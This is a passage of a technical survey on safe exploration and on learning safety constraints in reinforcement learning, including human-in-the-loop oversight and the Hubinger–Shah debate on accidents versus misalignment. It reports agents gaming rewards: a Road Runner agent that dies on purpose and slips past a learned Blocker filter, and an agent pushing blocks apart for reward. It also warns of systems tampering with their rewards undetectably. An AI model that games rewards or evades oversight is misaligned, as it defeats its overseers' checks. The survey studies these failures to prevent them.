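Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits a state below the threshold. After a finite number of measurements, it has found, to a chosen accuracy, every state that any algorithm could certify as safe from the same starting point.

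SafeMDP was tested on a digital model of a 120-by-70-metre patch of Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the safety threshold was 25°, so a move that climbed more than about 47 centimetres per metre counted as unsafe. In 525 rounds, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and kept out of a crater it could not have left. A version without the return condition soon got stuck, and one that ignored the threshold crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move.

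The proof requires far wider error bounds than this experiment used. In theory, the bounds extend √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate, with

β = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)

where B limits how complicated the safety function can be and γ measures how much t measurements could reveal. With t = 100, δ = 0.05 and a γ of only 1, the bounds extend more than 360 standard deviations. The experiment used √2, or about 1.4, and a normally distributed value falls below such a lower bound about 8% of the time. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration, and a rover on unfamiliar ground could not do that by trial and error.

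The same hazard can be modeled in either the dynamics or the cost. SafeMDP's dynamics treat Mars as flat, so every move succeeds, and a steep slope appears only as a low safety value. Moldovan and Abbeel, who studied similar terrain, put the slopes into the dynamics, as moves that the agent might be unable to reverse.

SafeMDP can waste effort because it maps the whole area the agent can safely reach, even if the task needs only a small part of it. GoOSE, the algorithm in the 2019 paper by Turchetta and colleagues, lets another algorithm choose the destination, and that algorithm may ignore safety. If GoOSE can certify that the destination is safe, the agent goes there. If not, GoOSE takes safe measurements relevant to that destination until it can certify it or rule it out.

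### What each method assumes

The table lists the information that some representative methods require about each part of the problem. "Signal" means that the agent receives the value when it acts.

| Method | Dynamics | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Unknown | Unknown | None, only a home state |
| ActSafe and SBSRL, with Gaussian processes | Unknown | Rule | Rule |
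| SageDynX | Unknown | Rule | Rule, as a set of permitted states |
| Shield | Simplified model given | Signal | Rule, in formal logic |
| CPO and Lagrangian methods | Unknown | Signal | Signal |
| SafeMDP | Known | Not used | Signal that varies smoothly |
| Murali and colleagues | Known | Signal | Signal that varies smoothly |
| GoOSE | Known | Signal | Signal that varies smoothly |
| Chirra and colleagues | Unknown | Signal | Judgement, with a known limit |
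| Low and Kumar | Unknown | Signal | Judgement, with an unknown limit |

No method in the table guarantees safety during learning when the dynamics are unknown and the cost is available only as a signal or a judgement. In that setting, the agent cannot predict which state an action will lead to or what the cost of that state will be.

### Guarantees under the wrong cost function

Every guarantee about cost concerns the function that the designer wrote. Let c be that function, and let c* be one that records all the harm people care about. The true expected cost of a policy π is then

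J_c*(π) = J_c(π) + J_(c* − c)(π)

A constrained method limits only the first term on the right.

In Safety Gym's Goal1 tasks, a robot must reach a goal while avoiding danger zones. The room also contains a vase, but Ray and colleagues state that the robot incurs no cost for hitting it. (The easier Push1 tasks exempt a pillar in the same way.) An agent that keeps out of the zones but pushes the vase around for all 1,000 steps of an episode has a cost of zero, below their limit of 25. In the harder Goal2 tasks, where touching a vase does carry a cost, the same behaviour could incur a cost of 1,000. The exemption is deliberate, but the agent would also count as perfectly safe if the designer had forgotten to give the vase a cost.

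A constraint can lead to more breakages. Suppose the quickest route to the goal crosses a danger zone, the second quickest runs through a vase, and only entering the zone counts as a cost. A robot without a constraint drives through the zone, but a robot with a cost limit of zero takes the second route and breaks the vase.

An *omitted hazard* like this is the hardest fault to notice, because the recorded cost is zero whatever happens to the vase. A stricter cost limit does not help, just as it does not help with the robot that slides down the stairs upright.

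Another fault is *wrong weights*, where the cost function includes every hazard but counts one too heavily or too lightly compared with another. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues gave every step with an unsafe contact a cost of 1, whatever the robot touched. An episode with 20 steps in a danger zone therefore costs 20, while one with five steps in contact with moving obstacles costs 5. If the obstacles stood for people and a designer thought each step of contact 50 times as bad as a step in a zone, the second episode should cost 250. Safety Gym also reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard, so its users can set separate limits.

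A *wrong limit* is easier to correct because it is a single number, but researchers do not agree on what that number should be. Ray and colleagues leave it to the designer and used 25 in their own tests. Wagner and colleagues allowed none, and Chirra and colleagues allowed 40 on their Goal tasks. With the point robot, their agent averaged about 35 unsafe steps per episode, which met their limit but would have exceeded either of the other two.

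*Faulty sensors* can undermine a well-written cost function. If a sensor missed the same share of collisions everywhere, the designer could compensate by lowering the limit. But suppose it detects 90% of collisions in a bright corridor and 10% in a dark one. A limit of 25 recorded collisions then allows about 28 real ones in the bright corridor or 250 in the dark one. If the robot earns more reward by driving carelessly, training will favour the dark corridor, where few of its collisions are recorded. The overall share of missed collisions then rises as the robot learns.

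SafeMDP is vulnerable to the same problem because its proof assumes that measurement errors average zero. In the rover example, firmness can drop by 2 units per metre, so an instrument that reads 2 units too high lets the rover certify ground up to a metre further than an accurate reading would allow.

### Moving the problem into the cost function

The *alignment problem* is the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. The vase example supports the criticism that constraints only move this problem into the cost function. Much alignment research tries to avoid handwritten safety rules, on the grounds that the people who write them will overlook some unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage it.

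This is correct as a criticism of the guarantees, because the proofs for ActSafe and SBSRL would still hold if the cost function ignored the vase. Ray and colleagues do not dispute that somebody has to specify the cost, but reply that a program can learn it from human data.

Ray and colleagues conjecture that prohibitions are easier to learn and reuse than goals, for two reasons. Algorithms that exploit the structure of a problem generally need less data, and the division into things to do and things to avoid is, in their view, a useful structure. Reward functions may also fail to transfer between tasks, since one for assembling widgets may contain very little about assembling doodads.

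### Do prohibitions transfer?

Much of the later evidence comes from *inverse constraint learning*, in which a program infers what is forbidden from demonstrations that avoid it. If a demonstrator passes up a shortcut that would have earned more reward, the shortcut probably breaks a rule. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses this method to learn a rule against collisions and applies it to a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

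*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) comes closest to testing the conjecture. Its method infers rules of safe driving from demonstrations of some manoeuvres, without being given each driver's reward. It then applies the rules to a new goal, such as driving straight on, which was not demonstrated. The paper reports an advantage over inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations instead. This supports Ray and colleagues' prediction, at least for driving.

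Other experiments show that a learned constraint can still work when the task changes, but they do not establish that a learned goal would do worse. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), a robot learned to avoid four cups and still avoided them when the researchers changed its starting points and goals. This was a mild test because the cups did not move. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits a demonstrator's apparent preferences into a part specific to the task and a part that should apply to any task, then reuses the second part with new objects.

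Several researchers have also changed the robot. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) took constraints learned with a simulated four-legged "ant" and applied them to an ant with two disabled legs and to a point robot with a different reward. The constraints learned by two comparison methods forbade so much that the new agents earned less reward than an agent trained without constraints. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the tests with a new method, which did slightly better than one earlier method and much better than two others on both reward and violations. How well constraints transfer therefore depends heavily on how the program learns them.

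Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function with Safety Gym's point robot and used it to train the four-legged Doggo robot on the same task. They left the robot's own acceleration and speed out of the cost function's inputs, so that it could depend only on the surroundings.

| Task | Cost function in training | Return | Safety result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | True | 2.69 | Violations on 0.63% of steps |
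| Circle | Transferred | 2.00 | Violations on 0.18% of steps |
| Goal | True | 1.45 | Cost of 40.9, with a limit of 40 |
| Goal | Transferred | 1.20 | Cost of 37.3, with a limit of 40 |

The transferred function was about as safe as the true one and somewhat more restrictive. But Doggo barely did the Goal task with either function, compared with the point robot, which earned about 25 on it. The experiment also changed the body and kept the task, whereas the conjecture is about changing the task for the same body. A script with access to the true cost supplied the feedback, so the results do not show how well a cost learned from people would transfer.

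*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised version of inverse constraint learning recovers every state from which failure is inevitable, rather than just the states in which the agent has already failed. A competent demonstrator avoids both kinds of state, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish them. Which states make failure inevitable depends on the demonstrator's dynamics, so a constraint learned from one robot may not transfer to another.

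The faster delivery robot near the stairs can lower its speed by only 1 square per step, so at speed 3 it must be at least 4 squares from the edge to stop in time. A demonstrator that can brake by 2 squares per step needs only 2 squares. The rule learned from that demonstrator therefore permits speed 3 at a distance of 2 or 3 squares, where the delivery robot is certain to fall. Because the rule also forbids going over the edge, the robot can still avoid these states if it plans ahead with a correct model of its own brakes. A filter that checks only the next state would not prevent the fall. Conversely, a rule learned from the delivery robot would keep the demonstrator away from squares that it could use safely.

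This problem does not arise when the same robot gets a new task, because its brakes have not changed. But a rule can be learned from demonstrations only where the demonstrator had something to gain by breaking it. If going through the vase would not have made any of the demonstrated routes quicker, the demonstrations contain no evidence that the vase matters, and the robot may drive into it when given a new task.

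## Learning the cost from people

When a cost exists only as a judgement, people have to turn it into labels before an agent can use it. People can label unsafe behaviour only if they see it, but a safe agent should not produce it. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, explain that in earlier methods, people evaluated what the agent had already done. The agent therefore had to visit an unsafe state before anybody could tell it that the state was unsafe. For example, the delivery robot would have to fall down the stairs before anybody could label the fall as unsafe.

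There are several ways to deal with this problem. A person can stop an action after the agent has chosen it but before it takes effect, or judge a simulation of it. A program can infer rules from safe demonstrations. Other methods allow unsafe behaviour during training and use the labels only to make the final policy safe. Researchers can also start from a safe policy and ask people only about policies that are still within the limits.

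### Blocking actions before they happen

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put a person between the agent and its environment:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The person lets it through, or replaces it with a safe action and gives the agent a penalty instead of the reward.
3. The computer records the state, the proposed action and the person's decision.
4. After enough decisions, a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate them and takes over from the person for good.

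The Blocker is a safety filter that learns from examples, so nobody has to write a formal rule or a cost function. An action is catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances.

Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari games. Two of the researchers oversaw the agents for about four and a half hours per game, and the Blocker then took over for another 12 to 24 hours. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

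| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

A comparison agent that received large penalties for catastrophes, but no blocking, never stopped causing them. In Pong, the reason was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent trained with blocking also kept attempting about one catastrophe per hundred episodes, so its final policy is safe only while the Blocker stays in place.

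In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by going on to the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably seen few examples like this, and it did not intervene. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A Blocker's errors therefore do more harm than its average error rate suggests, because an agent will keep exploiting an error that increases its reward.

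The labour needed is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per attempt. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. But the agent soon learned to avoid catastrophes, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days to collect. Oversight of this kind is cheap for a reckless agent and very expensive for one that seldom makes mistakes. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes while somebody is there to block them.

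They also chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. The faster delivery robot can't be saved that late, because once it is 3 squares from the stairs at a speed of 3, it falls whatever anyone does. Its overseer would have to step in earlier, which requires understanding the brakes as well as reacting quickly.

While the person is in charge, the safety of learning depends on that person's attention. Once the Blocker takes over, the rest of training and the deployed agent both depend on it, and no theorem limits how often it fails. *UniIntervene++* (2026) automates more of the oversight of a physical robot. A second agent learns when to take over from the robot's policy, what to do instead and when to hand back control, while a person stays ready to intervene if the second agent fails.

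### Judging behaviour that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have people judge imaginary behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), works as follows:

1. Collect recordings of the environment and train a *generative model*, which predicts how states begin and how they change with each action.
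2. Use the model to compose imaginary sequences of behaviour, and ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Train several neural networks to predict the labels. Repeat from step 2 until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
4. Deploy an agent that plans ahead with the generative model and the predicted labels.

The labels become a reward, with a penalty for unsafe steps, so the method has no separate cost limit.

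To choose each imaginary sequence τ, the program maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability of the sequence under the generative model and J(τ) measures how useful a label would be. ReQueST uses four versions of J. One favours sequences on which the networks disagree, and another favours novel ones. A third looks for high predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the networks wrongly consider good. The last looks for low predicted reward, so that the person sees plenty of unsafe behaviour. In a car-racing game, leaving out this last version did the most damage, because the car rarely left the road unless the program went looking for such cases.

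Reddy and colleagues tested safety in a simple navigation task. During training, the agent started in one corner of a square, near the goal and far from a trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner, near the trap. Agents trained only on feedback about their own real behaviour had never encountered the trap, and they entered it in 75% of tests. ReQueST's agent identified every unsafe state and never entered the trap, but Leike and Reddy show that it reached the goal in only about 60 to 80% of tests.

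This test was easier because the researchers wrote the dynamics into the model by hand and set λ to zero, so the program could generate hypothetical states anywhere in the square, whether or not the agent could reach them. As a check, they designed the task so that a program limited to feasible steps from the training corner should fail. The user was also simulated and made no mistakes.

In a real environment, the generative model has to depict danger well enough for a person to recognise it. That takes data, and collecting it may mean visiting the unsafe states the method is meant to avoid. Reddy and colleagues trained the model for the car-racing game on random behaviour, which can include such states. They argue that the harm is acceptable when spread over the many later tasks that can use the same model, and they suggest safe demonstrations as an alternative.

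*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested that alternative with real people. The agent has a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena and has to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall. The researchers then needed 10 hours of feedback on 700 short imaginary clips. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment was.

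The resulting agent ate two apples on average. A standard agent learned to eat all three, but fell more than 900 times even in its best training run. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and every fall during its training was a contractor's mistake. Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the procedure without any recordings of falls, and the agent was about as safe as before. The model did not need to learn what a fall looked like, because the contractor had marked positions near the edge as bad.

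Some dangers give no such warning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which is safe until the robot lets go. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises. People must also be able to recognise the harm. In a second arena, the distance between two blocks set the agent's reward, and touching them counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart to get a high reward and hardly attempted the task. The contractors could see the blocks, but the researchers warn that future systems may interfere with their own rewards in ways that people cannot detect.

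ReQueST can protect both the learning phase and the final policy, but it doesn't guarantee that either is safe. Learning is as safe as the collection of the recordings. The final policy relies on two learned models, and if the reward model overrates an unsafe state, the planner will steer the agent toward it. People may catch such errors before deployment by reviewing the imaginary sequences with high predicted reward.

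### Inferring rules from what people avoid

Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from demonstrations and needs no examples of unsafe behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers this work. Much of it builds on *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Scobee and Sastry (2019) look for the constraints that would make the demonstrations most probable.

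For an environment without chance, the usual model gives a trajectory τ the probability

P(τ | C) = exp(βR(τ))/Z(C)

if τ obeys the set of rules C, and zero otherwise. R(τ) is the return, β measures how strongly the demonstrator prefers higher returns, and Z(C) makes the probabilities of all permitted trajectories add up to 1. If a new rule removes a trajectory that the demonstrator never took, Z(C) shrinks and the demonstrations become more probable. The higher the return of the removed trajectory, the bigger the change.

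Suppose a human porter, who never falls, makes ten deliveries by the long route, for a return of 10 each. The stairs would have returned 16 and a detour through the loading bay 4. With β = 1/3, the probabilities are:

| Rules | Chance of choosing the long route once | Chance of choosing it ten times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.7% | 5 in 10 billion |
| No loading bay | 11.9% | 6 in 10 billion |
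| No stairs | 88.1% | 28% |
| No stairs and no loading bay | 100% | 100% |

The porter gave up 6 points on every trip by avoiding the stairs, which would be very unlikely if the stairs were allowed. Avoiding the loading bay is only weak evidence that it is forbidden, because the porter would seldom have gone there anyway.

Yet the demonstrations are most probable if both are forbidden. A program that only maximised their probability would forbid everything the porter had not done. The usual remedy, described in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is to look for the smallest set of rules that best explains the data. Scobee and Sastry start with no rules and repeatedly add the one that raises the demonstrations' probability most. Here, the program would add the rule against the stairs and should then stop. They tested their method on simulated behaviour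 and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

Even the smallest set may not be unique. The short route crosses four squares beside the stairs, and a rule against any one of them would explain the porter's behaviour equally well. If the program forbids only the third square, a robot with a new destination may still walk along the first two.

The porter's reward may also be uncertain. Perhaps the stairs are allowed but the porter has a bad knee, so the short route is worth 6 points instead of 16. A program that has to infer both the reward and the rules cannot tell from the deliveries alone whether the stairs are forbidden or the knee is bad, so most methods assume that the reward is known. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a general version of this. Without constraints, a standard method can recover the demonstrator's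 reward, except for changes that don't affect the best policy. Once a constraint restricts what the demonstrator does, rewards beyond these also fit the same behaviour.

Good demonstrations can also be hard to get. Low and Kumar argue that the demonstrator has to be both safe and good at the task. If a porter takes the long route out of habit, for example, the agent would learn a rule against stairs that are harmless. Chirra and colleagues add that people may be unable to demonstrate a task for a robot whose body is very different from theirs.

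Safe demonstrations do not make the learning phase safe. The usual algorithm trains a policy under its current rules, compares that policy with the demonstrations, changes the rules and repeats. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* builds on the method of Scobee and Sastry, which begins with no rules. A delivery robot that trained this way in a real building would take the stairs in the first round. This does no harm in a simulator, and the method can then make the final policy safer. However, a missing rule is as dangerous as a hazard left out of a handwritten cost function, whereas an unnecessary rule only reduces reward.

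### Labelling behaviour afterwards

Chirra and colleagues' method, RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), allows the agent to take unsafe steps during training. The evaluator can label a whole episode at once, as unsafe if it contains any unsafe step and as safe otherwise.

The difficulty is to work out which steps were to blame. The probability that an episode is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. Even if a network considers each of 1,000 steps 99% safe, the product is only about 0.004%, and training on such small numbers is unstable. RLSF therefore gives every step the label of its whole episode. With enough data, the estimated probability that a step is safe becomes

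p = g/(g + b)

where g and b are the numbers of times the step appears in safe and unsafe episodes. The learned cost is 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose every trip starts in the lobby and an untrained robot falls on 60 of its first 100 trips. The lobby then appears in 60 unsafe episodes and 40 safe ones, so RLSF wrongly gives it a cost. If the robot falls on only 4 of the next 100 trips, the lobby has appeared in 64 unsafe episodes and 136 safe ones, and RLSF no longer gives it a cost. The foot of the stairs appears only in unsafe episodes, so it always has a cost.

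If the labels are correct, the learned cost therefore errs only on the side of caution. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost. The proof assumes an ideal estimate, which a neural network only approximates. It also requires feedback on every state and an evaluator who notices every violation. If the evaluator misses most of the falls, the foot of the stairs will appear more often in episodes labelled safe than in those labelled unsafe, and its learned cost will be zero.

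To save labour, RLSF shows the evaluator only episodes with enough states the evaluator has not seen. In one comparison, this took about 1,950 queries on average and gave better results than other ways of choosing 2,000 queries. The table compares RLSF's average results with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true cost.

| Task | What each label covers | RLSF: return | RLSF: safety | True cost: return | True cost: safety |
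| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half Cheetah | Whole episode | 2,113 | Violations on 0.06% of steps | 2,787 | Violations on 0.42% of steps |
| Point Circle | Whole episode | 36.4 | Violations on 1.9% of steps | 45.3 | Violations on 0.4% of steps |
| Car Circle | Whole episode | 9.4 | Violations on 0.54% of steps | 14.3 | Violations on 0.84% of steps |
| Car Goal | One step | 24.3 | Cost of 41.3, with a limit of 40 | 27.4 | Cost of 41.7, with a limit of 40 |

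Labels for whole episodes were not enough in the Goal and Push tasks, where the robot touches small obstacles so briefly that the evaluator had to label single steps. Labelling every step of 1,950 episodes, each 1,000 steps long, would take nearly 2 million labels. A script did the labelling, as in Chirra and colleagues' transfer experiment, and they acknowledge that people would be less consistent.

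Low and Kumar's method, TraCeS, has to work without a known limit or a known number of constraints. After every step, it estimates the probability that the trajectory is safe so far. If that probability goes from 0.98 to 0.96 and then to 0.48, the last step has halved it, so TraCeS gives that step a score of 0.5 and most of the blame. TraCeS doesn't learn the cost and the limit separately because the result would be ambiguous. A total cost of 3 with a limit of 5, for example, produces the same label as a total of 4 with a limit of 6.

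The policy must then keep the expected share of safe trajectories above a chosen level, which Low and Kumar set at 0.9. To train it, they require the expected sum of the logarithms of the scores to be at least log 0.9, which is about −0.105. This condition would guarantee the 90% if the scores were accurate and every step counted equally, but they discount later steps. With γ = 0.99, a score of 0.5 at step 500 contributes only −0.005, so a policy could satisfy the condition even if half of its trajectories became unsafe at that step.

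Low and Kumar report results close to those of PPO-Lagrangian with the true constraints, again with a script as the evaluator. RLSF and TraCeS both aim at a safe final policy and do not protect the learning phase. Errors in the labels can make the final policy less safe.

### Starting within the limits and staying there

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the stricter requirement that every policy the agent runs during training must meet every constraint, including trial versions it runs only to collect feedback. People compare policies that are all within the limits, and their answers show which changes would bring the agent closer to a limit, so nobody needs to see a policy that exceeds one.

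Chen and colleagues use safety scores that must stay above a threshold, which amounts to a cost limit with the sign reversed. A policy's *margin* is the amount by which its expected score exceeds the threshold. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy many times and ask several people whether each run is acceptable. Convert the share of positive answers into an estimate of the margin, and subtract an error bound.
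2. Change the policy slightly in many random directions. Run each new version, and ask people which of two runs is more useful and which is safer.
3. From the answers, estimate the direction that most increases E(R) + η Σ log(margin), where the sum covers all the constraints and η is a small positive number.
4. Move the policy in that direction, but never so far that any margin could lose more than half its value.

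The logarithm pushes the policy away from the limits. When a margin drops from 0.5 to 0.05, the push becomes ten times as strong.

The theorem states that, over T rounds, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every margin of the main policy stays at or above cη and every margin of a trial version stays at or above cη/2. Here δ is the permitted chance of a bad estimate in one round. The constant c is

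c = (3/2) × (ℓ/(18mL))^m

where m is the number of constraints, L limits how fast a margin can change as the policy changes, and ℓ, which is at most L, measures how fast the policy can retreat from the limits it is near. Even in the best case, ℓ = L, c is 0.083 with one constraint and about 0.00001 with three. The guaranteed margin is positive but may be tiny.

The main assumptions behind the theorem are:

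- The designer knows a starting policy that meets every constraint with room to spare.
- Near the limits, some change to the policy improves all the small margins at once.
- Small changes to the policy's parameters have limited effects, and the designer knows the bounds.
- People's answers depend on the true scores through a known formula.
- The designer can rerun an episode with a changed policy and the same random events.

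As with ActSafe, someone has to supply the safe starting policy. The last assumption is easy to meet in a computer program but hard with a physical robot, because nobody can exactly repeat a disturbance such as a gust of wind.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a random problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. The starting policy had margins of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. Over 2,000 rounds, repeated with ten random seeds, no policy violated a constraint, and the smallest margin of any trial version was 0.048. A Lagrangian method that adjusts penalties violated a constraint in about two thirds of its rounds but ended with a higher return. A test on a language model showed the same trade-off.

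Both tests used simulated evaluators, and real ones would have had to answer a very large number of questions. Even in the less demanding version of the small problem, each round used 512 runs with 3 questions each and 256 pairs with 4 questions each, and 8 evaluators answered every question. That makes 20,480 answers per round and about 41 million per training run. In theory, halving the permitted shortfall in return multiplies the leading term in the number of answers by 256.

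The guarantee covers both the learning phase and the final policy, but only on average, so a single run can still do harm. Its error bounds account for random disagreement among evaluators, but not for errors they all share. Under the most common formula for people's answers, evaluators should accept half of the runs whose score is exactly at the threshold. If they accept 73% of them, the agent overestimates its margin by 1. The worst violation by the Lagrangian-style method in the small problem was 0.18, so an overestimate of 1 would have hidden all of that method's violations.

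## Whether unsafe exploration is a failure of competence or of goals

A robot may fall down the stairs because it misjudged the risk, or because its goal doesn't include avoiding falls. AI alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah disagreed about which of these failures research on safe exploration tries to prevent. They debated this on the Alignment Forum website shortly after the release of Safety Gym.

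Shah said that safe exploration in machine learning usually means that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident, though he was not recommending this definition. Hubinger doubted that the definition was clear, because it doesn't specify whose accident it is.

### Whose accident it is

Hubinger considered three possible answers:

- *The engineer's.* An accident is any failure that the designers did not intend. Hubinger objected that this covers most of AI safety.
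- *The model's own.* An accident is a failure that the trained model did not intend, or would not endorse afterwards. This makes sense only if the model has something like intentions. Hubinger had in mind a highly coherent *mesa-optimiser*, which is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal.
- *The loss function's.* The loss function is the score that training tries to improve, and in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward. An accident is then a failure that earns a very low reward. Hubinger objected that this includes every case in which a model generalises badly.

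The table applies these readings to four incidents with the delivery robot. It assumes that the robot pursues some goal coherently, which the model's own reading requires.

| Incident | Engineer's reading | Model's own reading | Loss function's reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fall costs 150 points. The robot does not know that the stairs are risky, and falls. | Accident | Accident | Accident |
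| A fall has no penalty. The robot knows the risk, takes the stairs and falls. | Accident | No accident, since it would take the same gamble again | Unclear, since the trip scores badly but the policy scores best |
| The robot slides down the stairs upright and hurts someone, and its sensor records nothing. | Accident | No accident | No accident |
| In training, the recipient always waited at a green door. The recipient has moved, but the robot still goes to the green door. | Accident | No accident | Accident |

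The upright slide is an example of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls *goal misspecification*, in which people give a system a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend. The trip to the green door is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the system learns the wrong general lesson from its training.

Judging accidents by the loss function also makes the result depend on details that have nothing to do with safety. If the company pays the robot at collection, a fall on the first step has a higher return than a successful trip, so the fall no longer counts as an accident.

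### Mistakes by the model's own lights

Hubinger found the model's own reading the most sensible of the three, but he argued that it does not describe a safety problem. A model that makes fewer mistakes by the standard of its own goal is more capable, even if that goal is bad. With a penalty of 150 points per fall, the stairs are worth 9.36 points to the delivery robot and the long route is worth 10. A robot that learns the true risk gains 0.64 points per trip by taking the long route, so anyone who wants a high-scoring robot already has a reason to teach it that risk.

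Shah agreed that the usual definition makes little sense for very powerful AI systems, because it takes the viewpoint of an engineer outside the system, but he defended it for current systems. People who train a self-driving car want it to learn without a single collision, and they can use their own knowledge to guide the training, for example through shields or the human overseers in *Trial without Error*. He argued that none of the algorithms in Safety Gym or the papers he cited could reasonably be said to improve exploration from the agent's point of view rather than the engineer's.

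The Road Runner agent is evidence for his view. Dying to repeat the first level was not a mistake as measured by the agent's score, and the Blocker intervened only because people had labelled such deaths unacceptable.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by what the AI system knows. A *mistake* is harm that the system did not know it would cause, such as a power cut after an agent overloads a transmission line that needed maintenance. *Misalignment* is harm that the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. Their remedies are better capabilities, shields, gradual deployment and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes.

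This division is consistent with Hubinger's argument that many accidents are failures of capability. But Shah and colleagues define knowledge very broadly, to include cases where a system has an "instinctive" bias or where training has taught it to sincerely believe that a harmful action is good. A robot that takes the stairs because training taught it that falls are fine could therefore count as misaligned, even though it hides nothing.

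Many failures may not reflect any consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and includes variance if its answers differ between attempts. In tests of models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one model family, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

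These results weaken the assumption that a model has stable intentions by which to judge its accidents. But bias doesn't imply a wrong goal. A robot with the right goal will make the same error every time if it always underestimates how slippery the stone is. A robot with a wrong goal can also pursue it clumsily, with scattered results.

### Exploration within and across episodes

Hubinger proposed a definition that does not mention accidents. It uses a distinction that Shah had introduced earlier in their exchange:

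- *Within-episode exploration*: the trained policy gathers information because doing so raises its return in the current episode.
- *Across-episode exploration*: the training algorithm tries different behaviour in different episodes to find out where the reward lies.

Suppose the company closes the short route, and builders block one of two corridors on the long route each morning, with equal probability. A wrong guess adds 8 steps to the robot's walk, so guessing adds 4 steps on average and gives an expected return of 6. If the robot can use one step to look round a corner and see which corridor is open, its return rises to 9. Training will therefore favour a policy that looks first, and looking is a form of exploration within an episode.

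This kind of exploration can be dangerous too. If the first step of each trip takes the robot to a lookout beside the stairs, with a 1% chance of a fall, looking still has an expected return of 8.90, so the robot will keep looking and fall about 10 times per thousand trips.

Epsilon-greedy explores across episodes. Its random choices give the training algorithm data it can use to improve later policies, but they are not part of any plan to do better on the current trip.

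Standard training algorithms improve the return of each episode, so the designer has to add something, such as random actions or a novelty bonus, to make the agent explore across episodes. These additions can lower the reward in the current episode. Hubinger thought the real aim of safe-exploration research was to reduce this loss, and proposed to define the field as the effort to improve across-episode exploration. By this definition, a robot that learns the slip rate from harmless slips on the long route explores better than one that learns it by falling.

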